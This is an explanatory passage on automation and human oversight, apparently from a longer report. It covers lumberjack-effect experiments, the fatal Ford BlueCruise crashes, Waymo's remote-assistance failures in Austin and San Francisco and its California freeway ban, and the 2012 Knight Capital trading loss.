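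Red Eléctrica agrees with much of this. It asked for penalties on generators that fail to regulate voltage, for slower changes in plants' output, and for equipment on the grid itself that can absorb or supply reactive power continuously.

The panel's recommendations are voluntary, but Spain has begun to change its practice. Within a week of the blackout, Red Eléctrica was running the grid more cautiously, in what it called reinforced operation. It has since begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage, and Bialek reports that Spain has adopted further rules on voltage control and stability.

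## Experiments on taking back control, and the Ford BlueCruise crashes

Experimenters can vary one thing at a time to test whether people cope better with less automation or a clearer display. An accident cannot show this because it happens once, to one crew. In the experiments, people get different amounts of automated help, the automation is made to fail, and researchers measure how well people carry on without it.

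Endsley and Kiris published an early experiment of this kind in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions, and the experimenters varied how much control people kept. After the program failed, poorer awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. People who had kept some part in the decisions stayed more aware. Bainbridge had described the same problem in process plants.

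### More automation, worse recovery

Such experiments led to an idea called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The more of a task a machine does, the better people and machine perform together while it works, and the worse people perform when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them had published with a colleague in 2014. DOA, or degree of automation, rises when the machine does more of a given stage of the work, or when it handles later stages, such as choosing an action as well as gathering information.

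The meta-analysis ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with people's results. A correlation of +1 means every increase in automation raised the result, and −1 means every increase lowered it.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
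| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts counted only statistically significant differences and treated the rest as ties. A half-second delay and a half-minute delay could therefore score the same.

Individual results also vary a good deal. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared several ways to divide work between a person and a computer in a simulated control task. By the meta-analysis's scoring, more automation was associated with better awareness in that experiment (+0.60) and made almost no difference to recovery (+0.03).

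The finding with the clearest lesson for designers is that operators performed worse after a breakdown when the automation had chosen what to do as well as analysed information. Among experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation between the added automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This suggests that a computer that diagnoses a leak and leaves the operator to pick the valve is safer, if it fails, than one that picks the valve too. But only two of the six experiments in this group measured recovery, so this often-repeated design rule rests on very little data.

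### The objection from the control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results apply well to real workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that a complex system's behaviour emerges from too many interactions for anyone to deduce it from laboratory tasks.

They also had data from professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure system, which came in a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. At one point a valve failed to close, as one had at Three Mile Island. Crews with more automation did not handle the failure significantly worse, and they scored better on the study's measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers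 of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation stops or gives bad advice. In this study a valve broke while the procedure system kept working, and a working system may well help people deal with a broken valve. They also object to the measure of awareness, because the experimenters asked operators how important various plant readings were, not what the readings were at that moment. An operator may know that a valve's position matters and still be wrong about whether it is open. The study had eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and did not measure routine performance. When the experimenters asked the operators directly about out-of-the-loop problems, their ratings did follow the lumberjack pattern.

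The point about the valve is convincing, and it weakens the study as a refutation. But it doesn't strengthen the evidence from students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect remains an open question in complex workplaces. The exchange also shows that "automation failure" covers different emergencies. When a plant breaks but its automation still works, the automation can help the crew, whereas the 737 MAX crews had to counteract their automation and the Air France 447 pilots lost theirs.

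### Hands on the wheel, and control of the car

Researchers have studied handovers most closely in driving, usually with simulators. The car drives itself while the participant does something else, until an alert called a takeover request signals the participant to drive.

An experiment at Delft University of Technology, described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), is typical. The simulated car travelled at 100 km/h while participants did an n-back task, a memory exercise in which they compared each new item with an earlier one. After an unpredictable interval of 30 to 60 seconds, they received a request to take over, seven seconds before the car would reach a collision ahead. Each participant did this nine times.

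A car at 100 km/h travels 194 metres in seven seconds. Full braking on a dry road, at 7.5 metres per second squared, takes about 51 metres, so a driver who only brakes must start within 143 metres, or just over five seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, which would leave more than two seconds to spare. But averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The driver's age, what else the driver is doing, the traffic, the type of alert and the urgency all affect the time, and some of the slowest drivers presumably had no reason to hurry. The review also describes 1,143 takeovers reported by four car makers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. It cautions that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

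*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of takeovers on real roads, cites a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues for this dependence on conditions. It also explains why a fast takeover is not necessarily safe. A driver can take the wheel in a second and still not know what is in the next lane. The quality of the takeover also depends on how much the driver has understood and how much visual and mental attention the other task still demands. Researchers therefore also record what happens afterwards, including how hard the driver brakes, how sharply the car moves sideways and how closely it passes the obstacle.

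*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) scores drivers' reaction times separately from the quality of their driving. Drivers took back control in nine scenarios, which combined three traffic densities with three tasks other than driving. The experimenters assessed driving quality from the drivers' own ratings and from objective measures. They used questionnaires and eye movements to estimate how aware the drivers were and how much mental capacity they had left.

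Air France 447 is an extreme example of the gap between taking over the controls and being in control of the machine, since the co-pilot took over at once but never regained full control of the aircraft.

Simulator drivers have a large advantage over real ones because they get a request to take over. Participants in an experiment with nine takeovers also learn to expect the next one. Two crashes in the United States in early 2024 show what can happen when the automation does not detect the problem and so makes no request.

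### San Antonio and Philadelphia

BlueCruise is a Ford system that steers and controls speed. On approved motorways, drivers can take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road and be ready to act. The main account of the two crashes is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both crashes, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at night.

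| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 120 km/h | 117 km/h |
| Speed limit | 113 km/h | 72 km/h, in roadworks |
| People killed | 1 | 2 |
| Longest possible view of the obstacle | about 12 seconds | about 5 seconds |
| Last distraction alert | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds | mostly on the navigation screen | ahead, probably on a phone |
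| Monitoring system's assessment | attentive | attentive |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | none, by driver or car | none, by driver or car |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit road. Investigators could not establish why, though its driver was heavily drunk. At least some of its rear lights were probably on, and a witness driving ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda in time to change lanes.

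With 12 seconds of clear road, the Ford driver could have waited more than nine seconds, until about 2.2 seconds before impact, and still stopped by braking hard. But in the last five seconds he looked at the road only three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Only the first of these glances, which ended 3.2 seconds before impact, came early enough for him to avoid the Honda by braking alone.

A glance of 0.4 seconds gives little sign that a car ahead is stationary. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* notes that the most promising models of takeovers treat drivers as accumulating evidence until they have enough to act. On a quiet road at night, the main evidence is looming, the growth of the vehicle's image as the driver gets closer. A car of width w at distance d fills an angle of roughly w/d radians, so if the driver approaches at speed v, the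 angle grows at this rate:

growth = w · v / d²

When a driver approaches a stationary car 1.7 metres wide at 120 km/h, the car's image widens by 0.03 degrees a second at ten seconds away, 0.12 at five seconds and 0.73 at two, so the visual evidence of the approach comes late. During the driver's glance from 3.6 to 3.2 seconds before impact, the Honda's image would have widened by only about a tenth of a degree. The driver later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

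People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people could usually spot a sudden hazard in less than half a second of driving footage when half of the scenes contained one. When only one scene in 100 did, they missed 57 per cent of the hazards after a brief view. A driver on an empty motorway is closer to the second situation, as is anyone who has relied on automation for months without incident.

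In Philadelphia, one motorist had stopped in the left lane to help another whose car had broken down. The Ford's driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal standard of 0.08, and was travelling far above the speed limit. At her speed she had about three seconds to start braking and still stop in time, compared with more than six at the speed limit. A car that swerved away in front of her may have hidden the stopped cars for some of those three seconds.

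### Why neither car braked

Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling faster than 105 km/h. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking for no reason on a motorway is dangerous. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention this limit.

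Automatic emergency braking was a separate system, and neither driver had turned it off. It would brake only at the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the combined camera and radar system identified a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react in these conditions.

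The driver was therefore the only dependable protection against hitting a stopped vehicle at motorway speed. Boeing had made a similar assumption about pilots, but MCAS at least made the control column heavy and the trim wheel turn. BlueCruise kept the car centred and at a steady speed until the collision, which feels the same as normal operation to a driver who is looking elsewhere.

The NTSB attributes both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. The evidence for this is stronger in San Antonio, where a sober owner who knew the system had looked at a screen for long periods despite two alerts. In Philadelphia, alcohol, speed and a phone could have caused the same crash in an ordinary car, and the board could not interview the driver or find out how well she knew BlueCruise.

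Studies disagree on whether partial automation makes drivers less attentive. The NTSB cites numerous studies on real roads that found more phone use and other side tasks, and longer glances away, while the automation was on. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis, describes the earlier literature as mixed, with some studies finding a marked increase in glances off the road. Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to the regulator between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal, but these figures cannot settle the question because calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven with the system on. The count is also unreliable, since Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB.

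### Watching the driver's eyes

A camera on the steering column tracked each driver's gaze and head position. If the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, the system gave an alert, then more urgent ones, and eventually braked. But a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The San Antonio driver's short glances kept restarting it, so he got no alert in the last five seconds before the crash, although he spent four of them looking at the screen.

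In Philadelphia the camera had a different weakness. An image from two seconds before the crash shows the driver holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person sit in the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone, the system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets stricter requirements for its top ratings.

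| | Ford's system in 2024 | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | not counted | alert after 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks away |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | not detected | detected |

Detecting the phone would probably have produced another alert in Philadelphia. The effect of the stricter rules in San Antonio is less clear. The alert that came eight seconds before impact would have come a useful two to five seconds sooner. The driver had also looked away for at least 14 seconds in just over half a minute, but the surviving data do not show whether he looked up for two seconds between the alerts, which would have reset the count.

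Both drivers responded to their alerts. The San Antonio driver had nearly six seconds to start braking after his last alert, but he went back to looking at the screen. According to the system, the Philadelphia driver's eyes were back on the road within three seconds. An alert can get drivers to look at the road without restoring their attention to driving, just as they can grab the wheel quickly without having control of the car.

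The crashes are good evidence of what Ford's monitoring missed, but they don't show how many crashes it has prevented. The NTSB wants the American regulator to require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

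Another approach is to give the driver something to do. The NTSB cites research in which drivers who shared the steering with the automation were more engaged, though the car stayed in its lane less precisely. It also cites research in which drivers did considerably more side tasks with a manufacturer's newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its older one. The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern, which the research found in ordinary drivers on real roads.

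### Displays and adaptive automation

Accident investigators often ask for displays that make the state of the automation clearer, as the BEA did after Air France 447. Such displays could plausibly help, but the experimental support is weak. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays reduced the effect of a breakdown, though it had too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

The BlueCruise crashes suggest what information a display could usefully give drivers. A display cannot show a hazard that the sensors have missed, but it could show which vehicles the system is tracking. An attentive driver might then notice that one is missing, though a driver absorbed in the navigation screen would gain little. Because the car always measures its own speed, the display could also warn drivers each time they exceed 105 km/h that the cruise control will no longer slow down for stopped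 traffic.

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does, ideally in response to how busy the operator is. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* reports an experiment in which 30 people ran a simulated control task while also watching a gauge. The experiment compared five levels of automation, with the automation switched on for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 per cent of the time. Compared with the level of automation, the share of time it was on had little effect on awareness or main-task performance. It mostly changed how heavy the workload felt and how well people watched the gauge.

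Giving work back to operators at intervals therefore does not seem to keep them aware of the situation, although that is one of the main hopes for adaptive automation. The experiment used set proportions of time, so it did not test the more ambitious version, which measures workload from moment to moment and responds to it. The Delft researchers want to adapt the warning time instead of the automation. That could help drivers who are slow to take over, provided the car detects its limits early enough to give a longer warning.

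### When supervisors of robots step in

Timing an intervention well also depends partly on knowing the machine. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four unknown tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some experience with robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Everyone watched the same recordings and could intervene once per tunnel by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to compare how much of the tunnel the robot covered with and without the intervention. Unlike in an accident, they knew what would have happened without the intervention.

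Novices stepped in earlier than the intermediate and experienced groups, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to a wall, while the other groups gave it more time to free itself. The robot did not cover significantly more ground, statistically, after novices intervened than it did alone, but it did cover more with the other two groups. In one tunnel, however, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. It had made no serious mistake there until late in the run, so most interventions interrupted it while it was working properly.

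Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, about the same as the experienced supervisors (6.8) and higher than the intermediate group (4.2), though only 19 people answered. Letting the most confident person decide when to override would therefore have been a mistake. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

These differences are less certain than the statistics make them look. The analysis treats each person's four runs as if four different people had made them, the robot's own performance comes from a single run in each tunnel, and there were only five experienced supervisors. Waiting also carried little risk in this task, since a stuck robot only loses time. A driver who gave BlueCruise a few more seconds to correct itself would be taking a much greater risk.

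### Testing automation as a teammate

Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues have proposed that automation should meet the demands people normally make of a teammate. A teammate behaves predictably, lets others see what it is doing, accepts direction, and notices when a partner no longer understands what is happening. A manufacturer could turn these demands into specific tests and run them on a design before selling it. The 2024 version of BlueCruise would have passed some of these tests and failed others.

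| Requirement | A possible test | BlueCruise in the two crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | After reading the manual, can drivers say when the car will not brake? | Failed: the manual left out the limit at 105 km/h |
| Shows its state | Does the driver learn in time that the system is not responding to an obstacle? | Failed: no warning until the last 0.2 seconds in Philadelphia, and no sign of one in San Antonio |
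| Accepts direction | Can the driver correct it without switching it off? | Passed: drivers could adjust the steering within the lane |
| Notices its partner's state | Does it distinguish an attentive driver from one using a phone or screen? | Failed: it rated both drivers attentive |

The tests need participants who are bored, busy with something else and not expecting a failure. Boeing's simulator trials of MCAS were unrealistic in a similar way, because they left out the accompanying warnings. A fair test of BlueCruise would include a long uneventful drive and a single stopped car, with no alert. It would need many drivers, because each can be properly surprised only once.

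Many systems also involve more than one person. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argues that researchers should study automation failures within a system of several people and machines. A test with one driver in one car would not reveal a problem like the one in the handover between the two pilots of Lion Air 610.

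## Waymo, 2025–2026: driverless cars that ask remote staff for help

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. A Ford with BlueCruise relies on its driver to step in when the automation reaches its limits. When a Waymo car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it instead sends a question to a staff member who may be on another continent.

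This arrangement failed in two ways in the winter of 2025–26. In Austin, Texas, a remote worker gave a car the wrong answer, and it drove past a school bus that was picking up children. In San Francisco, a power cut led cars to send so many requests for help that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked emergency crews.

### Advice from a distance

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, but the vehicle still drives itself. In remote driving, the person controls the vehicle's movements, perhaps with a steering wheel and pedals. *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the engineer Philip Koopman, explains this distinction, which comes from an industry consortium.

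A Waymo car that needs help sends a specific question to a remote agent, and the car's software can use the agent's answer or reject it. The agents do not watch the cars continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The American staff include a team that handles collisions and talks to the police.

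A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and agents abroad. A car at 50 km/h covers about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay matters a lot to someone steering the car, but very little to someone advising a car that has stopped.

Waymo told the US Senate that it has never used remote driving on the road. Some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 3 km/h, but they had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 16 km/h, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies.

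People disagree about whether advising a driverless car counts as driving it. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares remote assistance to air traffic control, because the car can refuse guidance and stay in a safe state. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that somebody who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. His objection is strong when a single word determines whether the car moves, as it did in Austin.

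### Austin: the car stopped, and the answer was wrong

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the street had no barrier between the two directions of traffic.

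The preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), sets out what followed:

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
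5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

There was no crash. If nobody had answered, the car would presumably have waited until the bus moved, so the agent's intervention very probably made things worse. This was automation bias in reverse, since the car acted on a person's answer despite the evidence in front of its sensors.

As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or why the software accepted the answer. Senator Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated pictures. Neither looks likely. The agents with foreign licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The car was stationary, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have hidden the signals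 from an agent watching through its cameras, though a much longer delay might have.

The event came a month after Waymo announced a recall over the same problem. In October 2025, the federal road safety regulator had opened an inquiry into Waymo cars passing school buses, and in December Waymo told the regulator it would update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The violations continued, including one two days after the East Oltorf Street event. Austin's school district has counted at least 19, and a television station found at least six more in Atlanta, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. The NTSB describes a remote agent's role only in the 12 January event, so remote advice may have played no part in the others.

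Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, about 39.3 million times a year in the United States by one survey's estimate. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street had human drivers. Those drivers made separate mistakes, but a software fault can repeat in every car that runs the same version.

### San Francisco: too many questions at once

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

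The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. In some cases a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for a reply. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of its service, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post it published three days after the power cut.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and for the first few hours Waymo noticed no particular difficulty. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to the depot because its own premises had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for help rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

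Waymo's cars recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The county transport authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The total also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, most crossings at such signals would have involved no stop that long.

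A stationary car can still delay an ambulance crew even when the averages are good. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city filed with the same regulator, describes three cases.

| Dispatch time | Emergency | Effect of a stationary Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| 2:18 p.m. | Fire at the substation | Firefighters had to move it to make room for more crews |
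| 5:14 p.m. | Ambulance call near 7th Street | The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Fire near Grant Avenue | It blocked a second fire crew, and a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo at 5:53 |

A shortage of remote staff does not explain the substation case, which happened well before the surge in requests. In the other two cases, the city could not easily reach anyone who could move the car. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the car near Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

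The city found reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. The city acknowledges that its records were not designed to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut. Staff were also too busy to write everything down, so the count is probably low.

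### How a backlog grows

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile phone connection. Waymo says the cars' questions to remote staff became backlogged. If questions arrive faster than staff can answer them, the number of waiting cars keeps growing.

In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 cars on the road, and each sends a question every 100 minutes on average, which makes 10 questions a minute. The company employs enough staff to answer 20 a minute. If the cars send their questions independently of one another, more than 20 will arrive in only about one minute in 600, and the staff will soon catch up.

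A power cut then leads each moving car to send a question every 25 minutes. Now 40 arrive each minute, the staff still answer 20, and the backlog starts to grow by 20 cars a minute. The growth slows later, because a waiting car sends no new questions. If B cars are waiting, the change in the backlog each minute is:

(1,000 − B) / 25 − 20

About 350 cars are waiting after half an hour. The backlog stops growing at 500 cars, when half the fleet is stationary and each car waits 25 minutes for an answer.

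| Response to the power cut | Cars waiting once the backlog settles |
|---|---|
| No change | 500 |
| Half as many staff again | 250 |
| Twice as many staff | 0, with no capacity to spare |
| Each car asks only every 100 minutes, as on a normal day | 0, with half the capacity to spare |

Reducing the number of questions therefore works better than adding many staff, but if the company does this after half an hour, the 350 waiting cars still take about another half hour to clear. A similar delay may help explain why San Francisco's incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

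Staffing based on averages works only while the cars' problems are unrelated, and a bigger fleet can make this weakness worse. With 10,000 cars, the normal load is 100 questions a minute, and random variation is proportionally smaller. On an ordinary day, staff who can answer 130 questions a minute would cope about as well as staff who could answer 20 a minute did for the smaller fleet. A company that wants to save money would therefore keep less spare capacity per car. In the same power cut, 400 questions a minute would arrive and about two-thirds of the fleet would end up waiting.

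The order in which remote staff answer requests also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free particular cars first. He suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

Since the December 2025 power outage in San Francisco, Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. Its product director told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the company can now mark a region as having no power, so cars there need not contact remote staff at unlit traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns the company when questions about unlit lights suddenly increase. Waymo apologised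 at the hearing and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not give the number of extra staff, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). It also would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software.

These changes deal well with another power cut, but an earthquake or a flood would raise different questions and could cut the cars off from the staff altogether. Since 1 July 2026, California law has required companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator by telephone within 30 seconds.

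### Should the car ask or decide?

Remote staff are useful because no designer can foresee everything a car will encounter on the road. A person may understand a police officer's gesture or an improvised diversion that the software cannot interpret. A single car waiting a minute for that help on a quiet street causes little disruption. Without remote staff, the car would have to proceed despite the uncertainty or stay where it was until someone came to retrieve it.

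Both failures also support giving the car more authority. In Austin, the car had done the right thing before the agent answered. In San Francisco, the cars could handle dark signals, but their requests for confirmation caused a traffic jam. Smith adds that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not deserve its official classification as a vehicle that needs no human to take over. Stopping is safe when a car is alone on the road, but it may not be when an ambulance is behind it.

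The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo's own analysis of 271 million miles found 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury.

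These figures support keeping the cars on the road, but they do not show how much the cars should depend on remote staff, because they measure the cars and the staff together. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the safety record is due to the staff. Crash rates also do not count delays to ambulances.

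The two failures suggest that how the car handles a question should depend on the harm a wrong answer could cause. At a dark signal, the car can follow the ordinary rule for a four-way stop and ask only if something else is unusual. At a school bus, one person's "No" should not be enough to cancel a protective stop while the sensors still detect a stop arm. The car could wait or send the question to a second agent. This would sometimes leave a car stuck behind a bus with a broken stop arm, which is a minor problem if it happens to one car at a time. After Three Mile Island, the NRC similarly stopped operators from relying on a single reading to turn off emergency cooling.

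### The freeway restrictions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the Waymo car to slow it down.

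California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), and cited repeated entries into construction zones. The restriction covers the commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them, but kept its service on ordinary streets. The company said the incident on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

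Earlier fixes had not solved the problem. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents. In June it filed a recall that described more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed work zones, and it resumed the rides later in the year. Before it lifts the new restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

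Neither the DMV's stated reasons nor KQED's and Potter's accounts of the November incidents mention any involvement by remote staff. The cars may never have sent a request for help. If their software did not recognise the closure, the closure would not have triggered one, and extra staff would have made no difference.

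## Knight Capital, 2012, and the rules on stopping software and AI systems

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program it had stopped using years earlier restarted and traded shares for about 45 minutes. While looking for the fault, staff removed new software from the servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight's system had no check to make it stop and request help, as a Waymo car can when it is uncertain, so it kept trading until people stopped it.

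The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. The order was part of a settlement in which Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### One server without the update

Knight's order router took in customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. Without the count, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely.

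In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installing the code missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

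Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The limit was $2 million, but nothing connected it to the router. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic halt at the limit would have stopped the router almost at once. A limit that low might also have stopped it on ordinary busy days, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped it within a minute.

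### Why removing the new code spread the fault

The staff's attempted repair made things worse in four steps:

1. Before 1 August, Power Peg was on the servers but did nothing, because no order carried the flag that started it.
2. On 1 August, flagged orders arrived. The new code handled them properly on seven servers, and Power Peg started on the eighth.
3. Staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers.
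4. Flagged orders kept arriving, and now they started Power Peg on those servers as well.

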